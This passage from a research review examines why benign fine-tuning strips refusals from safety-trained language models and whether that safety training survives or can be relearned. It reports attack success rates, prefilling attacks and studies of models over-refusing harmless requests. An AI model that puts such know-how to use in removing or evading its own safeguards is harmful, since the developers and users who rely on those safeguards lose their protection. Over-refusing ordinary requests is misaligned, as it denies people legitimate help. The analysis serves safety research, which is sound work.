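Guo and colleagues looked for the change in the weights as well as in the representations. Their first tool is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in its weights. They estimated it separately for each block of weights $w$, from $N$ requests $x_i$ with desired answers $y_i$:

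$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^\top, \qquad g_i = \nabla_{w} \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The desired answers were refusals for safety and correct answers for the science questions used as a comparison. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a direction in which the weights could move, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction. Moving the weights a distance $\alpha$ in that direction worsens the behaviour by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\alpha^2$. A move of 0.5 therefore worsens it by roughly 1 unit when $\lambda = 8$, but by only 0.01 when $\lambda = 0.08$.

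In the released Llama model, the top direction accounted for 0.491 of the curvature for refusals and 0.271 for science questions, counting only the 64 largest eigenvalues in each block. Refusal therefore seems to depend on fewer directions than scientific knowledge does. The gap is modest by another estimate, which gives 8 important directions for refusals and 11 for science.

Extra safety training reduced the curvature for refusals, measured by the largest eigenvalues, about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples then flattened the middle layers further, but curvature rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer's feedforward part. In a model trained on science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold there. Guo and colleagues conclude that the disrupted step from recognition to refusal lies near the output.

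The 11.2-fold rise, however, may partly be another measure of the lost refusals. The matrix consists of gradients on refusals, which are tiny when the model predicts refusals well. With two possible tokens, the gradient with respect to the gap between their logits is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right one. When $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the squared gradient grows 2,500-fold without any change in how the network is built. A model that no longer refuses will show larger gradients on refusals for this reason alone, but it won't show the same rise on science questions if it still answers most of them. The same effect could explain why safety training lowered the curvature, since the 100 test requests came from the safety training set. It doesn't explain the more interesting result, that the rise was confined to the last layers.

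Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to the representation after each layer, as if the network ended there. At each layer, they took the highest logit among a set of tokens that begin refusals and subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin compliant answers. In the safety-trained model, this refusal margin became positive near the output. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal logit still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rose earlier and further, so the margin never became positive.

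That looks like the hidden facts in Palit and colleagues' models, where the right answer kept much of its support but a new answer overtook it. However, the measurement covered only harmful requests. Without harmless requests for comparison, a rising refusal logit could reflect a general tendency to begin responses with certain words. The frozen probes fill this gap by comparing the two kinds of request.

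Activation patching is the only one of the three measurements that intervenes in the model. Guo and colleagues ran the same harmful request through the safety-trained model and its fine-tuned version, copied the representation after one layer from one model into the other, at the position where the answer begins, and let the rest of the network run. They scored the effect as the share of the difference in refusal margin that the copy transferred:

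$$\text{Effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

If the fine-tuned model has a refusal margin of −4, the safety-trained model has +6, and the patch gives +1, the effect is 5/10, or 50%. The effect was larger at deeper layers. Copying the safety-trained model's representation after the final layer restored 96.9% of its refusal margin, and Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the final layer is the dominant cause.

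That conclusion doesn't follow. Only a normalisation and the readout come after the final layer, so copying the representation at this point copies the result of all the layers. The effect would be close to 100% whether the damage began in layer 1 or layer 32, and the missing 3.1% mainly reflects small differences in the readout.

The smaller effects of patches in earlier layers are more informative. If an undamaged representation is patched in at layer 15 and the model still complies, something after layer 15 must be pushing it towards compliance. This may not be damage to the later layers, because the patch replaces the representation at only one position. The later layers still draw information from the fine-tuned model's own representations at every other position, so damage in the early layers could still affect the output. Patching every position at once would prevent this.

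### Bottom layers or last layers

Zheng and colleagues point to the opposite end of the network. In their biography model, the bottom layers were where the weight changes after the collapse differed most from the old ones. They also tested these layers in Llama 2 7B Chat, whose ASR rose to 99.8% after fine-tuning on ten damaging examples. When they froze the bottom three layers during that fine-tuning, the ASR was 79.6%, and when they froze six, it was 1.15%.

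The striking result from freezing the bottom six layers doesn't establish that fine-tuning normally does its damage there. Freezing about a fifth of the network also leaves fewer ways to fit the new examples, and may simply slow the change. The jump between three layers and six is surprising under either explanation. Freezing the top six layers instead would be a good comparison. If that protected refusals equally well, the position of the frozen layers would matter little.

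Cao and colleagues used probes and reached a third answer. At the template's last token, versions that lost refusals began to differ from versions that kept them at a point between 30% and 69% of the way up the network, depending on the model. The difference was visible by the halfway point in five of the eight models and was greatest in the last third. Cao and colleagues explicitly state that the change is not a last-layer effect. Both they and Guo and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in architecture can't explain the disagreement.

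*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two ends. It proposes that the bottom layers hold the representations and that their connection to the output breaks. Freezing the bottom layers then protects the representations while the connection adapts. This fits the probe results, which show that the harm signal survives, but it doesn't explain the freezing result. The signal at the end of the request survived in all 138 versions without any freezing, so it hardly needed protection. And if the connection breaks near the output, freezing the bottom layers should not have saved it.

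Both the bottom and top layers could matter if small changes add up from layer to layer. A slight shift in the bottom layers alters the input to every layer above, and those layers can add to the shift until, near the output, compliance overtakes refusal. Guo and colleagues would then be observing where compliance overtakes refusal, and Zheng and colleagues would have blocked one of the places where the shift starts. This explanation is plausible and fits the gradual divergence that Cao and colleagues found, but it is a guess. A more direct test would combine the bottom layers of a safety-trained model with the top layers of its fine-tuned version, and vice versa, and check which hybrids refuse.

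The two teams also used different models and very different data. Fine-tuning on ten examples written to undermine refusals may change different parts of a network than fine-tuning on 100 everyday instructions.

### Why ordinary data reach the weights that matter

Guo and colleagues found that gradient conflict affects how badly benign data damages safety training but isn't necessary for the damage. Gradient conflict, a common explanation for this damage, means that a few of the examples happen to push the weights directly against safety training. Sets of 100 ordinary examples with little such conflict still raised the attack success rate (ASR) of the team's Llama versions to between 53% and 71%.

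If fine-tuning conflicts only slightly with safety training, the damage it does is hard to explain. Suppose that refusals depend on 10 directions in a model with a billion weights. A random update would put only about one part in a hundred million of its squared length into those directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training may start out harmless in this way and then curve into the directions that refusals depend on.

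A model with only two weights shows how. Let $x$ be an ordinary weight and $y$ one on which refusals depend, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be

$$L = -x - c\,xy$$

At the start, the gradient points entirely along $x$, so the first step leaves $y$ alone. But as soon as $x$ has grown, increasing $y$ reduces the loss too. After a short training time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $\tfrac{1}{2}ct^2$. If the damage to refusals is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$, then

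$$\text{damage} \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\,\lambda c^2 t^4$$

Training twice as long does 16 times the damage. A check of the first step would have found nothing wrong.

Springer and colleagues generalise this to a full network with what they call the Alignment Instability Condition. It requires that a behaviour depend on a few directions of high curvature, that the first fine-tuning gradient $g$ be nearly orthogonal to them, and that the curvature of the new task bend the path towards them with at least a strength $\gamma$. Write $P$ for the projection onto the sensitive directions, $F$ for the Fisher matrix, $\theta(t) - \theta^*$ for the total change in the weights and $\varepsilon$ for the small initial overlap. They prove that for a short time

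$$\|F^{1/2}P(\theta(t) - \theta^*)\| \ge \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3)$$

A companion theorem shows that the damage is at least half the square of the left-hand side, minus an error that grows with the cube of the distance travelled. Combining the two gives the main result, that damage grows with the fourth power of training time.

The combined result is less secure than either theorem alone. Distance grows roughly in proportion to time, so the error is of order $t^3$, which for small $t$ is larger than $t^4$ and could obscure the effect. Establishing the law requires a further argument that this error vanishes, as it does in the two-weight example. The bound is also uninformative until $t$ exceeds about $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, because its right-hand side is negative before then.

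Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two models, with 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights. As the theory predicts, curvature for safe answers was concentrated in a few directions. With full fine-tuning, the weight change generally overlapped more with those directions for the datasets that did more harm, though one harmful dataset was an exception. With LoRA, the pattern was unclear. They did not measure the bending because it would take too much computation, so the central mechanism remains untested. In practice, fine-tuning does not always cause damage. LoRA training on dialogue summaries or mathematics barely changed the larger model's average harmfulness, which was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after on a scale from 1 to 5.

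In practice, the loss of refusals doesn't appear to follow a fourth-power law either. In Cao and colleagues' runs that lost refusals, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after 25 of the 200 steps. Under a fourth-power law that held throughout training, only about one four-thousandth of the damage would occur in that first eighth. These runs don't refute the theorem, because it covers only a brief initial period and measures probabilities instead of refusals, but for the same reasons it can't be used to explain them.

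In Zheng and colleagues' biography model, the early steps moved within the old task's space and did the damage, and the later steps were closer to orthogonal. Springer and colleagues' theory predicts the reverse order, with orthogonal steps first and damage later. The two teams measure different kinds of orthogonality in different models, but neither result suggests that near-orthogonal updates will preserve refusals.

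Springer and colleagues' theory requires safety to depend on a small set of directions, and Guo and colleagues describe refusal in similar terms. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions specific to safety in five open Llama and Qwen models and found none. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* reports that the parts of weight space that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and that prompts with different safety implications activated overlapping representations. Cao and colleagues' near-perfect probes are compatible with this result, because two sets of representations can overlap in most directions and still separate cleanly in one. But the result does mean that concentrated curvature doesn't prove there is a separate safety mechanism. Guo and colleagues compared how concentrated the curvature was for refusals and for science, which doesn't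 show whether the leading directions were the same.

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) attributes the drift to the model's training history. It hypothesizes that long early training establishes the dominant behaviour and safety training moves the model only slightly away from it, so later fine-tuning tends to carry the model back. The paper uses that history to define a reversion direction in activation space and measures how closely the drift during fine-tuning follows it. The cosine similarity was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. Every measured value was higher than at least 99% of random directions would give, but this is a weak test because fine-tuning never moves representations at random.

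The researchers ran a better test by blocking drift along the reversion direction. With the drift blocked, the rate of harmful answers after 100 steps was 8.5%, compared with 19.0% without blocking, and there was little loss of performance on the new task. Drift along this direction therefore seems to cause part of the damage, at least in this set-up. The researchers don't claim that it is the only direction that matters for safety.

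Yang, Zhang and colleagues report in *AsFT* that moving a model's weights at right angles to the line from the unaligned model to its aligned version also quickly damages safety. This can be consistent with a drift back along the path of training, because the reversion direction describes representations, while the line in *AsFT* describes weights. A sideways move in the weights can still carry the representations back towards where they were before safety training.

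## Whether quick recovery shows that safety training survived

Training on ten refusals can bring a chat model's attack success rate (ASR) back to nearly zero. This may revive what safety training left in the weights, or it may teach the model to refuse again from scratch. The main recovery experiments don't show which, because they didn't include a model without safety training that was trained on the same refusals. There is good evidence that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests, but much less evidence that this ability comes from safety training.

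### A rule is easy to teach twice

The biography test was convincing because the recovery data didn't overlap with the missing facts, so it couldn't have taught them to the model. Zheng and colleagues call this lack of overlap crucial, and their definition of spurious forgetting requires it.

The paper describes the ten recovery examples in the safety experiment only as not coming from the old dataset, which is a much weaker condition than no overlap. Requests for help with burglary and with fraud are different items, but refusing either one applies the same rule. Any model that can already tell which requests are harmful might learn this rule from a few examples and apply it to hundreds of test requests, even without ever having had safety training. The safety experiment therefore fails the no-overlap condition and doesn't meet the paper's own definition.

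The biography experiment involves a general skill too. Retraining on half of Task 0 may have retaught the model how to retrieve facts from names, but that didn't matter because the experiment tested whether the model still had the facts. If refusal has the same two parts, recognising harm corresponds to the facts and refusing corresponds to the skill of answering. The ten refusals may have retaught the model to refuse, which is what safety training is supposed to add.

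Guo and colleagues give a similar account of refusal, in which models learn representations of harmful content during pretraining, safety training connects these representations to refusals, and benign fine-tuning disrupts the connection. If so, fine-tuning breaks what safety training built, while the representations that survive come from pretraining. The model could then really have lost its safety training, even though it would only seem to have forgotten what harm is.

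### Teaching refusals to models that had none

Models without safety training can learn to refuse from fairly few examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three pretrained models that had no chat training (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B). They trained versions of each on 20,000 ordinary instructions, either alone or with 100 to 2,000 safety examples, which were harmful instructions paired mostly with refusals. Without safety examples, the fine-tuned LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Automatic harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples and were substantially lower with 500 to 1,000. Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

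The gap between ten examples and 500 is weak evidence that a formerly safe model relearns much faster than a new one learns, because the new models had a harder task. Their 500 refusals were mixed with 20,000 examples of compliance, while the recovery experiments retrained models on safety examples alone. Bianchi and colleagues also didn't test any number of refusals between zero and 100, and their models are now very old. A recent pretrained model might need far fewer refusals if it trained on nothing else.

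Another of their results suggests that a model without safety training can recognise objectionable content to some extent and still produce it on request. They turned hateful instructions into questions about the model's opinion by putting "Do you think that" in front of them. The version trained without safety examples answered these questions safely, but gave unsafe responses when told to write the same thing. Some of its ability to recognise such content may have come from its ordinary training examples, since another company's model had written them and could have passed on some of its caution.

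Too many safety examples caused over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B on 50 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. After training with 2,000 safety examples, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of them, even though the training also included 20,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers suspect that the training data included too few harmless requests of this kind.

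Zheng and colleagues' recovery data contained ten refusals and no helpful answers, and one of the refusals, about a legal eviction, was a mistake. Ten examples are far fewer than 2,000, but none of them showed the model which requests it should not refuse.

### Two missing controls

A never-aligned control is a comparable model without safety training that gets the same recovery examples. In the main account of their safety experiment, Zheng and colleagues include no such control and compare the recovered model only with its own earlier states. Guo and colleagues compare several models, but even their baseline is a released chat model that already refused about 94% of the harmful requests. Pretrained versions of the chat models in both studies are publicly available, so adding this control would have been fairly easy.

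Guo and colleagues' model versions with different amounts of safety training could have served as a partial substitute. If recovery draws on earlier safety training, a model with 10,000 extra safety examples should need fewer refusals to recover than one with none. But ten refusals reduced the ASR to 0% in both model families, so no difference could appear. Recovery runs with one, two or five examples would have been more informative.

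Guo and colleagues used 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples, and they don't report whether ten would also have been enough. If ten would have been too few, longer fine-tuning makes recovery harder, as we would expect if it gradually erodes safety training.

The other missing control is a test of over-refusal, which neither paper's main safety score measures. Guo and colleagues tested general abilities after recovery, but they used exam-style questions, and few of these are likely to resemble dangerous requests. The drops on BoolQ after some of the repairs therefore don't show whether the models had started refusing harmless requests.

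### Signs that something survived

Researchers usually answer the relearning objection with measurements from inside fine-tuned models. Cao and colleagues' frozen probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in models that had stopped refusing. But probes can also distinguish these requests in pretrained models that have had no safety training, so the surviving signal may be what lets any model learn to refuse quickly. A better check would be to train a probe on a chat model and apply it unchanged to the pretrained model that the chat model was built from. If the probe worked there too, safety training would have contributed little to the signal.

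Guo and colleagues' curvature measurements may show a trace of safety training itself. After benign fine-tuning had removed most of its refusals, the Llama version trained on 10,000 extra safety examples still had lower curvature for refusals in most middle layers than the released model. But benign fine-tuning also lowers curvature in those layers, so isolating the effect of the extra safety training would require the same measurement on the released model after benign fine-tuning.

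The refusal phrase is better evidence because its effect grew with the amount of earlier safety training. Starting the answer with an apology cut the attack success rate by 59% in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and by 96% in the version with 10,000.

The two versions' different starting rates don't seem to explain the gap. The version with 256 examples started at an ASR of 85.7%, or about six harmful answers per refusal. The phrase reduced this to about 0.53 harmful answers per refusal, an 11-fold drop in the odds. The same drop would have taken the other version from 59.6% to about 12%, but its ASR fell to 2.1%, a 68-fold drop in the odds. More safety training thus seems to have left something that benign fine-tuning didn't remove, although this is one comparison on one model.

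It may have left something very simple. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote all 10,000 example refusals, so the fine-tuned model may mainly have learned how such a refusal continues after the apology. Language models tend to continue a refusal they have begun, even without safety training. In Qi and colleagues' tests, refusal phrases cut the ASR of Llama 2's base model, which had no safety training, by at least 77%. Guo and colleagues didn't try the phrase on harmless requests, which would have shown whether the model still refused only harmful ones.

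### Matching patterns of losses

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares the losses of six chat models on 330 harmful examples before and after ordinary fine-tuning. A high loss means that the model assigns the text a low probability. The losses before and after had a correlation above 0.99 for four of the models and about 0.8 for the other two. On ordinary instructions, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.55. Bach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential regions of the weight space rather than erasing it.

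The correlations don't support that conclusion, because they are almost the same whether or not the model is safe. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation with the original model on harmful text was 0.994 after fine-tuning made the model unsafe and 0.996 after the researchers restored its safety. The correlation on ordinary data rose much more during the repair, from 0.01 to about 0.46.

Correlation also ignores the overall level of the losses. Suppose the original model has losses of 8, 9 and 10 on three harmful texts, and the fine-tuned model has losses of 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1, although the fine-tuned model assigns all three texts a much higher probability. Separately, the matching pattern may come from pretraining, when a model learns which texts are probable, rather than from safety training. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions should do little to change how the model ranks harmful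 texts. Bach and colleagues didn't compare the chat models with pretrained models that had never had safety training, which might well show the same pattern.

Their repair experiment provides better evidence about whether safety training survived. The method changes the weights to make harmful text less probable while limiting the damage to performance on ordinary tasks. It doesn't use example refusals, so it can't teach a model to refuse by imitation. Llama 3.1 8B originally gave harmful responses to 1.4% of the test requests. Fine-tuning raised this to 25.5%, and the repair lowered it to 3.0%. This is some evidence that some of the safety training survived fine-tuning, although the same method might also make a model safer if it had never had safety training.

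The repair did not fully restore the model, however. When the researchers began its answers with four tokens that were not a refusal, it went on to give harmful answers 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% for the original model. The repair had undone about 93% of the damage on plain requests but only about half when answers were started this way. A recovery test that uses only plain requests can make a model look almost completely restored when it still lacks much of its original robustness.

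### Measuring the savings

Ebbinghaus's savings score can be adapted to safety training:

$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{recover}}}{n_{\text{first}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{recover}}$ is the number of safety examples a formerly safe model needs to reach a given standard, and $n_{\text{first}}$ is the number a never-aligned control needs to reach it. The standard should limit both errors, for instance by requiring an ASR below 5% and an over-refusal rate below 10%.

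Suppose the formerly safe model needs 10 examples. If the control needs 200, the savings are $1 - 10/200$, or 95%, and the earlier safety training has made relearning much easier. If the control needs only 12, the savings are $1 - 10/12$, or about 17%, and the earlier training has made little difference.

The intuition behind Zheng and colleagues' argument comes from comparing ten examples with the more than 100,000 that they say safety training typically uses. With those numbers, the formula gives savings of 99.99%. But 100,000 is the number developers use, not the smallest number that would work. Developers also want more from safety training than refusals of the blatantly harmful requests in AdvBench, such as sensible answers to borderline requests and resistance to deliberate attempts to get around the training.

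Even a well-measured savings score would not show what percentage of the safety training survived. The first few refusal examples may produce most of the improvement, in which case a small remnant of earlier training could make many examples unnecessary. Researchers should therefore report both error rates for both models after one example, two, five and so on, not just a single score.

### A test that could decide the matter

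A decisive experiment would start with two copies of the same pretrained model and give both the same general chat training, using data that must contain no refusals. Bianchi and colleagues point out that models trained on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations inherit some of ChatGPT's guardrails, so an unfiltered dataset could spoil the control. One copy would then get safety training, and the other would get an equal amount of training on harmless data.

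The researchers would give both copies the same benign fine-tuning until the safety-trained one answered most harmful requests. They would then retrain both on the same refusals for the same number of steps. The refusals would cover some kinds of harm, such as fraud, but not others, such as violence. Finally, they would test both copies on harmful requests from the omitted categories and on harmless requests that resemble them. The table gives three invented outcomes.

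| Safety-trained copy: harmful requests refused | Safety-trained copy: look-alikes refused | Never-aligned copy: harmful requests refused | Never-aligned copy: look-alikes refused | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 30% | 5% | Safety training survived |
| 95% | 5% | 93% | 6% | Refusals are easy to learn afresh |
| 95% | 80% | 94% | 82% | Both copies refuse almost anything suspicious |

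The wording of the test requests should vary too. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions. A few refusal examples may teach a model with no earlier safety training a narrower rule than the one a safety-trained model regains, and a test with only one type of wording would miss this difference.

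Omitting some categories of harm from the retraining makes relearning them harder but not impossible, since a model retrained to refuse questions about fraud could generalize to violence. A stricter test would use refusals that no general rule predicts. Suppose that safety training teaches a model to refuse questions about 50 invented substances and answer questions about 50 others, with names that don't indicate which group each belongs to. After benign fine-tuning, researchers retrain the model on half of each group and test it on the rest. If it sorts the remaining 50 correctly, that information must have survived from the original training. This test would follow the same design as the biography test, but with refusals instead of birthdays. Models might store arbitrary refusals differently from ordinary ones, so a positive result wouldn't show that every kind of safety training survives.

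Researchers could also try an easier version on existing models by looking at their distinctive mistakes, such as Llama 2's refusal to explain a legal eviction. If a recovered model repeats the original's mistakes on harmless requests outside the recovery data, and a never-aligned control given the same examples makes different ones, the recovered model has probably kept part of the original model's refusal boundary. Keeping it would matter in practice because ten examples might restore refusals of obviously dangerous requests but can't convey all of a developer's decisions about borderline ones.

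### Detecting spurious forgetting automatically

*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* proposes a detector that would identify spurious forgetting during training, without waiting for a recovery test. Its central measure is alignment depth. The method scores each token of an answer from 0 to 1 by how closely the model's output agrees with the correct answer. The depth is the number of tokens before this score first drops below 0.7. A depth of up to 5 counts as shallow, and one above 10 as deep.

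The detector combines the overall alignment score $A$, an estimate of reversibility $R$ and the drop in performance $\Delta P$. With the paper's typical weights, the formula is

$$S_{\text{spurious}} = 0.4(1-A) + 0.4R + 0.2\,\Delta P$$

Forgetting counts as spurious if this score and $R$ are both above 0.6 and $A$ is below 0.7. The paper reports that the detector identifies the type of forgetting correctly 86% to 91% of the time.

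This accuracy doesn't show that the detector can recognise recoverable learning. The experiments used text classification, not refusals, and labelled forgetting by how each model was trained. Forgetting counted as spurious if the bottom 30% of the layers had been frozen, and as true if the model had trained for ten epochs with very little old data. The detector may therefore have learned to distinguish the two training methods. It is also odd to use frozen bottom layers as the mark of spurious forgetting, because Zheng and colleagues freeze those layers to prevent it.

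Recovery took 9 to 13 seconds in the group labelled spurious and 115 to 168 seconds in the other group. But the method prescribes a light repair of the output layer for spurious forgetting and more extensive retraining for true forgetting, so the different repairs may explain some of the gap.

Alignment depth does little to distinguish spurious from true forgetting. It was about 3 both after standard training and in the spurious group. In a separate comparison, models with frozen layers had a depth of at most 3 whether the paper classed their forgetting as spurious, true or mixed.

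The formula also conflicts with the paper's example of a detected case, in which $A$ is 0.48. The figures for that case put $R$ at no more than 0.62, and the largest performance drop in the spurious group was 0.35. Even with these maximum values, the score is $0.208 + 0.248 + 0.07$, or about 0.53, below the threshold of 0.6.

A better version of the detector would still be limited when applied to refusals, because it compares a model only with its own earlier state. It could show that the model's representations of harmful requests had stayed the same, but not whether they came from safety training or existed before it.

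## Unwanted behaviour that safety training hides but does not erase

Safety training is a round of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning often hides earlier learning without erasing it, safety training may do the same to what a model learned in pretraining, including how to help with harmful requests. The evidence for this is better than the evidence that safety training survives later fine-tuning, mainly because some of the experiments include a comparison with a model that never learned the material, which the refusal experiments lack.

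### The pull of the larger dataset

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity. The paper won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, a major conference on language technology.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. The more probable the model finds a token, the fewer bits the program needs to store it: one bit for a token with probability 1/2, ten bits for one with probability 1/1,024. A text $x$ therefore takes

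$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_k -\log_2 p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})$$

bits, where $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for each token given the tokens before it. This is the ordinary training loss in different units, so a model that fits a dataset better also compresses it better. The compression rate $\gamma$ is the compressed length divided by the original length, with an adjustment that makes different datasets comparable.

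The main theorem concerns a large dataset $D_1$, which stands for pretraining, a much smaller one $D_2$, which stands for safety training, and a still smaller one $D_3$, which stands for later fine-tuning. As $D_3$ grows, the model compresses both of the others less well, but $D_2$ suffers far more:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

Here $l$ is the size of $D_3$ relative to $D_2$, and $\Theta$ means equality up to a constant factor. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as safety training, fine-tuning that raises the model's loss on pretraining text by 0.001 bits per token would raise its loss on safety data by roughly 1 bit per token. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the less stiff spring further, and dataset size corresponds to stiffness.

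This would explain why safety training is fragile, but not why a model would return to its pretrained behaviour. Both compression rates get worse, whereas a return to pretraining would improve the fit to pretraining text. The theorem also treats the model as if it trained on all three datasets together. In practice, the later fine-tuning happens last and uses only its own data, so nothing in it preserves the model's fit to the larger dataset. Guo and colleagues' Llama models lost their refusals first, as the theorem would suggest, but then lost most of their general knowledge too, which does not fit a return to pretraining.

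One experiment tests the idea more directly. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved copies at three stages. They trained later copies on answers from earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers from later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, sometimes clearly (0.23 against 0.32) and sometimes by almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721). But this could be because the later copies had already been through the earlier stage, or because answers from an earlier copy are easier to predict.

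In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable text, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on smaller amounts of negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on a larger number of desirable examples behaved better at first, but they got worse faster in the second stage and ended up worse than the other models. The decline later slowed and levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the model nearing its pretrained state.

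The second dataset taught the undesirable behaviour directly, so the fall can be explained without any pull towards pretraining. Surprisingly, the better-trained models ended up worse than the others. A pull proportional to distance could bring them down to the others' level but not below it, so something else must contribute.

The initial fall was also faster in larger models (Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in later snapshots of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. If this trend continued, the largest current models would lose their safety training most easily, but that is a large extrapolation from these results. Cao and colleagues' 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model also lost fewer refusals than the 8-billion-weight one, although the two differed in training as well as size.

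If models are elastic, better pretraining data should also make good behaviour harder to remove. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, one of which had seen extra text about well-aligned AI. The data affected the models' initial behaviour, but narrow fine-tuning on bad advice made all four misbehave to a similarly extreme degree. This counts against the simplest version of elasticity, though text about AI is probably too small a part of pretraining to make models much more resistant to fine-tuning.

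### Whether elasticity and spurious forgetting can both hold

Ji and colleagues call a model elastic if a simple operation, using far less data than its alignment training, can return its behaviour close to what it was before that training. Zheng and colleagues' definition of spurious forgetting has nearly the same form, but it concerns the recovery of what a model seems to have forgotten. Spurious forgetting therefore predicts that a model which has stopped refusing still retains its safety training, whereas elasticity predicts that a safety-trained model returns easily towards its pretrained behaviour.

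Both can be true of the same model, because its weights can hold two tendencies while a small change determines which one appears. Ji and colleagues also measure distance by a model's outputs, so even a model that had fully returned to its pretrained behaviour by that measure might relearn refusals faster than one that had never learned them.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive both effects from one formula. Let $\pi^+$ be the probability that the model's answer will be aligned and $\pi^-$ the probability that it won't. Let $\tilde{\pi}^+_i$ and $\tilde{\pi}^-_i$ be the probabilities of the next token $i$ in each case. In the simplest version of the theory, training towards target probabilities $p_i$ changes the chance of an aligned answer in proportion to $\pi^+\pi^-$ times the sum of two forces:

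$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^+\sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^+_i)^2 + \pi^-\sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^-_i)^2$$

$$F_{\text{drive}} = \sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^+_i - \tilde{\pi}^-_i)\,p_i$$

The rebound works against the kind of answer the model mostly gives, and it is stronger when those answers are alike. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and its compliant answers have ten equally likely openings. If its refusals also have ten equally likely openings, the rebound is $-0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.08$. If every refusal opens with the same word, it is $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.89$, about eleven times as strong. This could explain why Ji and colleagues' better-trained models ended up worse, if more training made their answers more uniform. Unlike in elasticity, pretraining has no special role in this rebound, which acts on strongly misaligned models just as it does on strongly aligned ones.

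Recovery is quick because of the driving force, which is large when the model's own aligned answers resemble those in the training data. A model that never had safety training seldom refuses, and its refusals are probably worded differently from the training examples. A model that learned to refuse and then largely stopped may refuse just as seldom, but it does so in the wording it learned, so each new training example has more effect. Huang, Chen and Dong report that models realigned faster the second time in experiments on safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment.

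That is a saving in Ebbinghaus's sense, but a comparison with a never-aligned model would be stronger evidence. The theory deals with fine-tuning base models, which in the first round may have to learn how to answer requests at all as well as which ones to refuse. The models could also retain little more than the wording of a refusal.

### Abilities and facts that return

The idea that fine-tuning covers abilities without deleting them is older than the theory of elasticity. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers often learn a "wrapper", a minor change on top of an ability they already have. Some of their models learned to count one letter in a string during pretraining and another during fine-tuning. In some runs, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the first skill. A higher learning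 rate sometimes did more lasting damage.

They also pretrained small language models on simple stories, some of which had plot twists, and fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. They then trained these models to write twists again, and gave the same training to a control model pretrained on stories without twists. One fine-tuned model and the control each started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had twists, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

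The control makes this good evidence that the fine-tuned model still had something to recover. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may rest on only 16 stories, but the training loss supports the same conclusion, since the control's loss never fell as low as that of the fine-tuned models. If safety training is also a wrapper, benign fine-tuning may remove it and expose the earlier behaviour. That fits elasticity better than it fits the idea that safety training survives.

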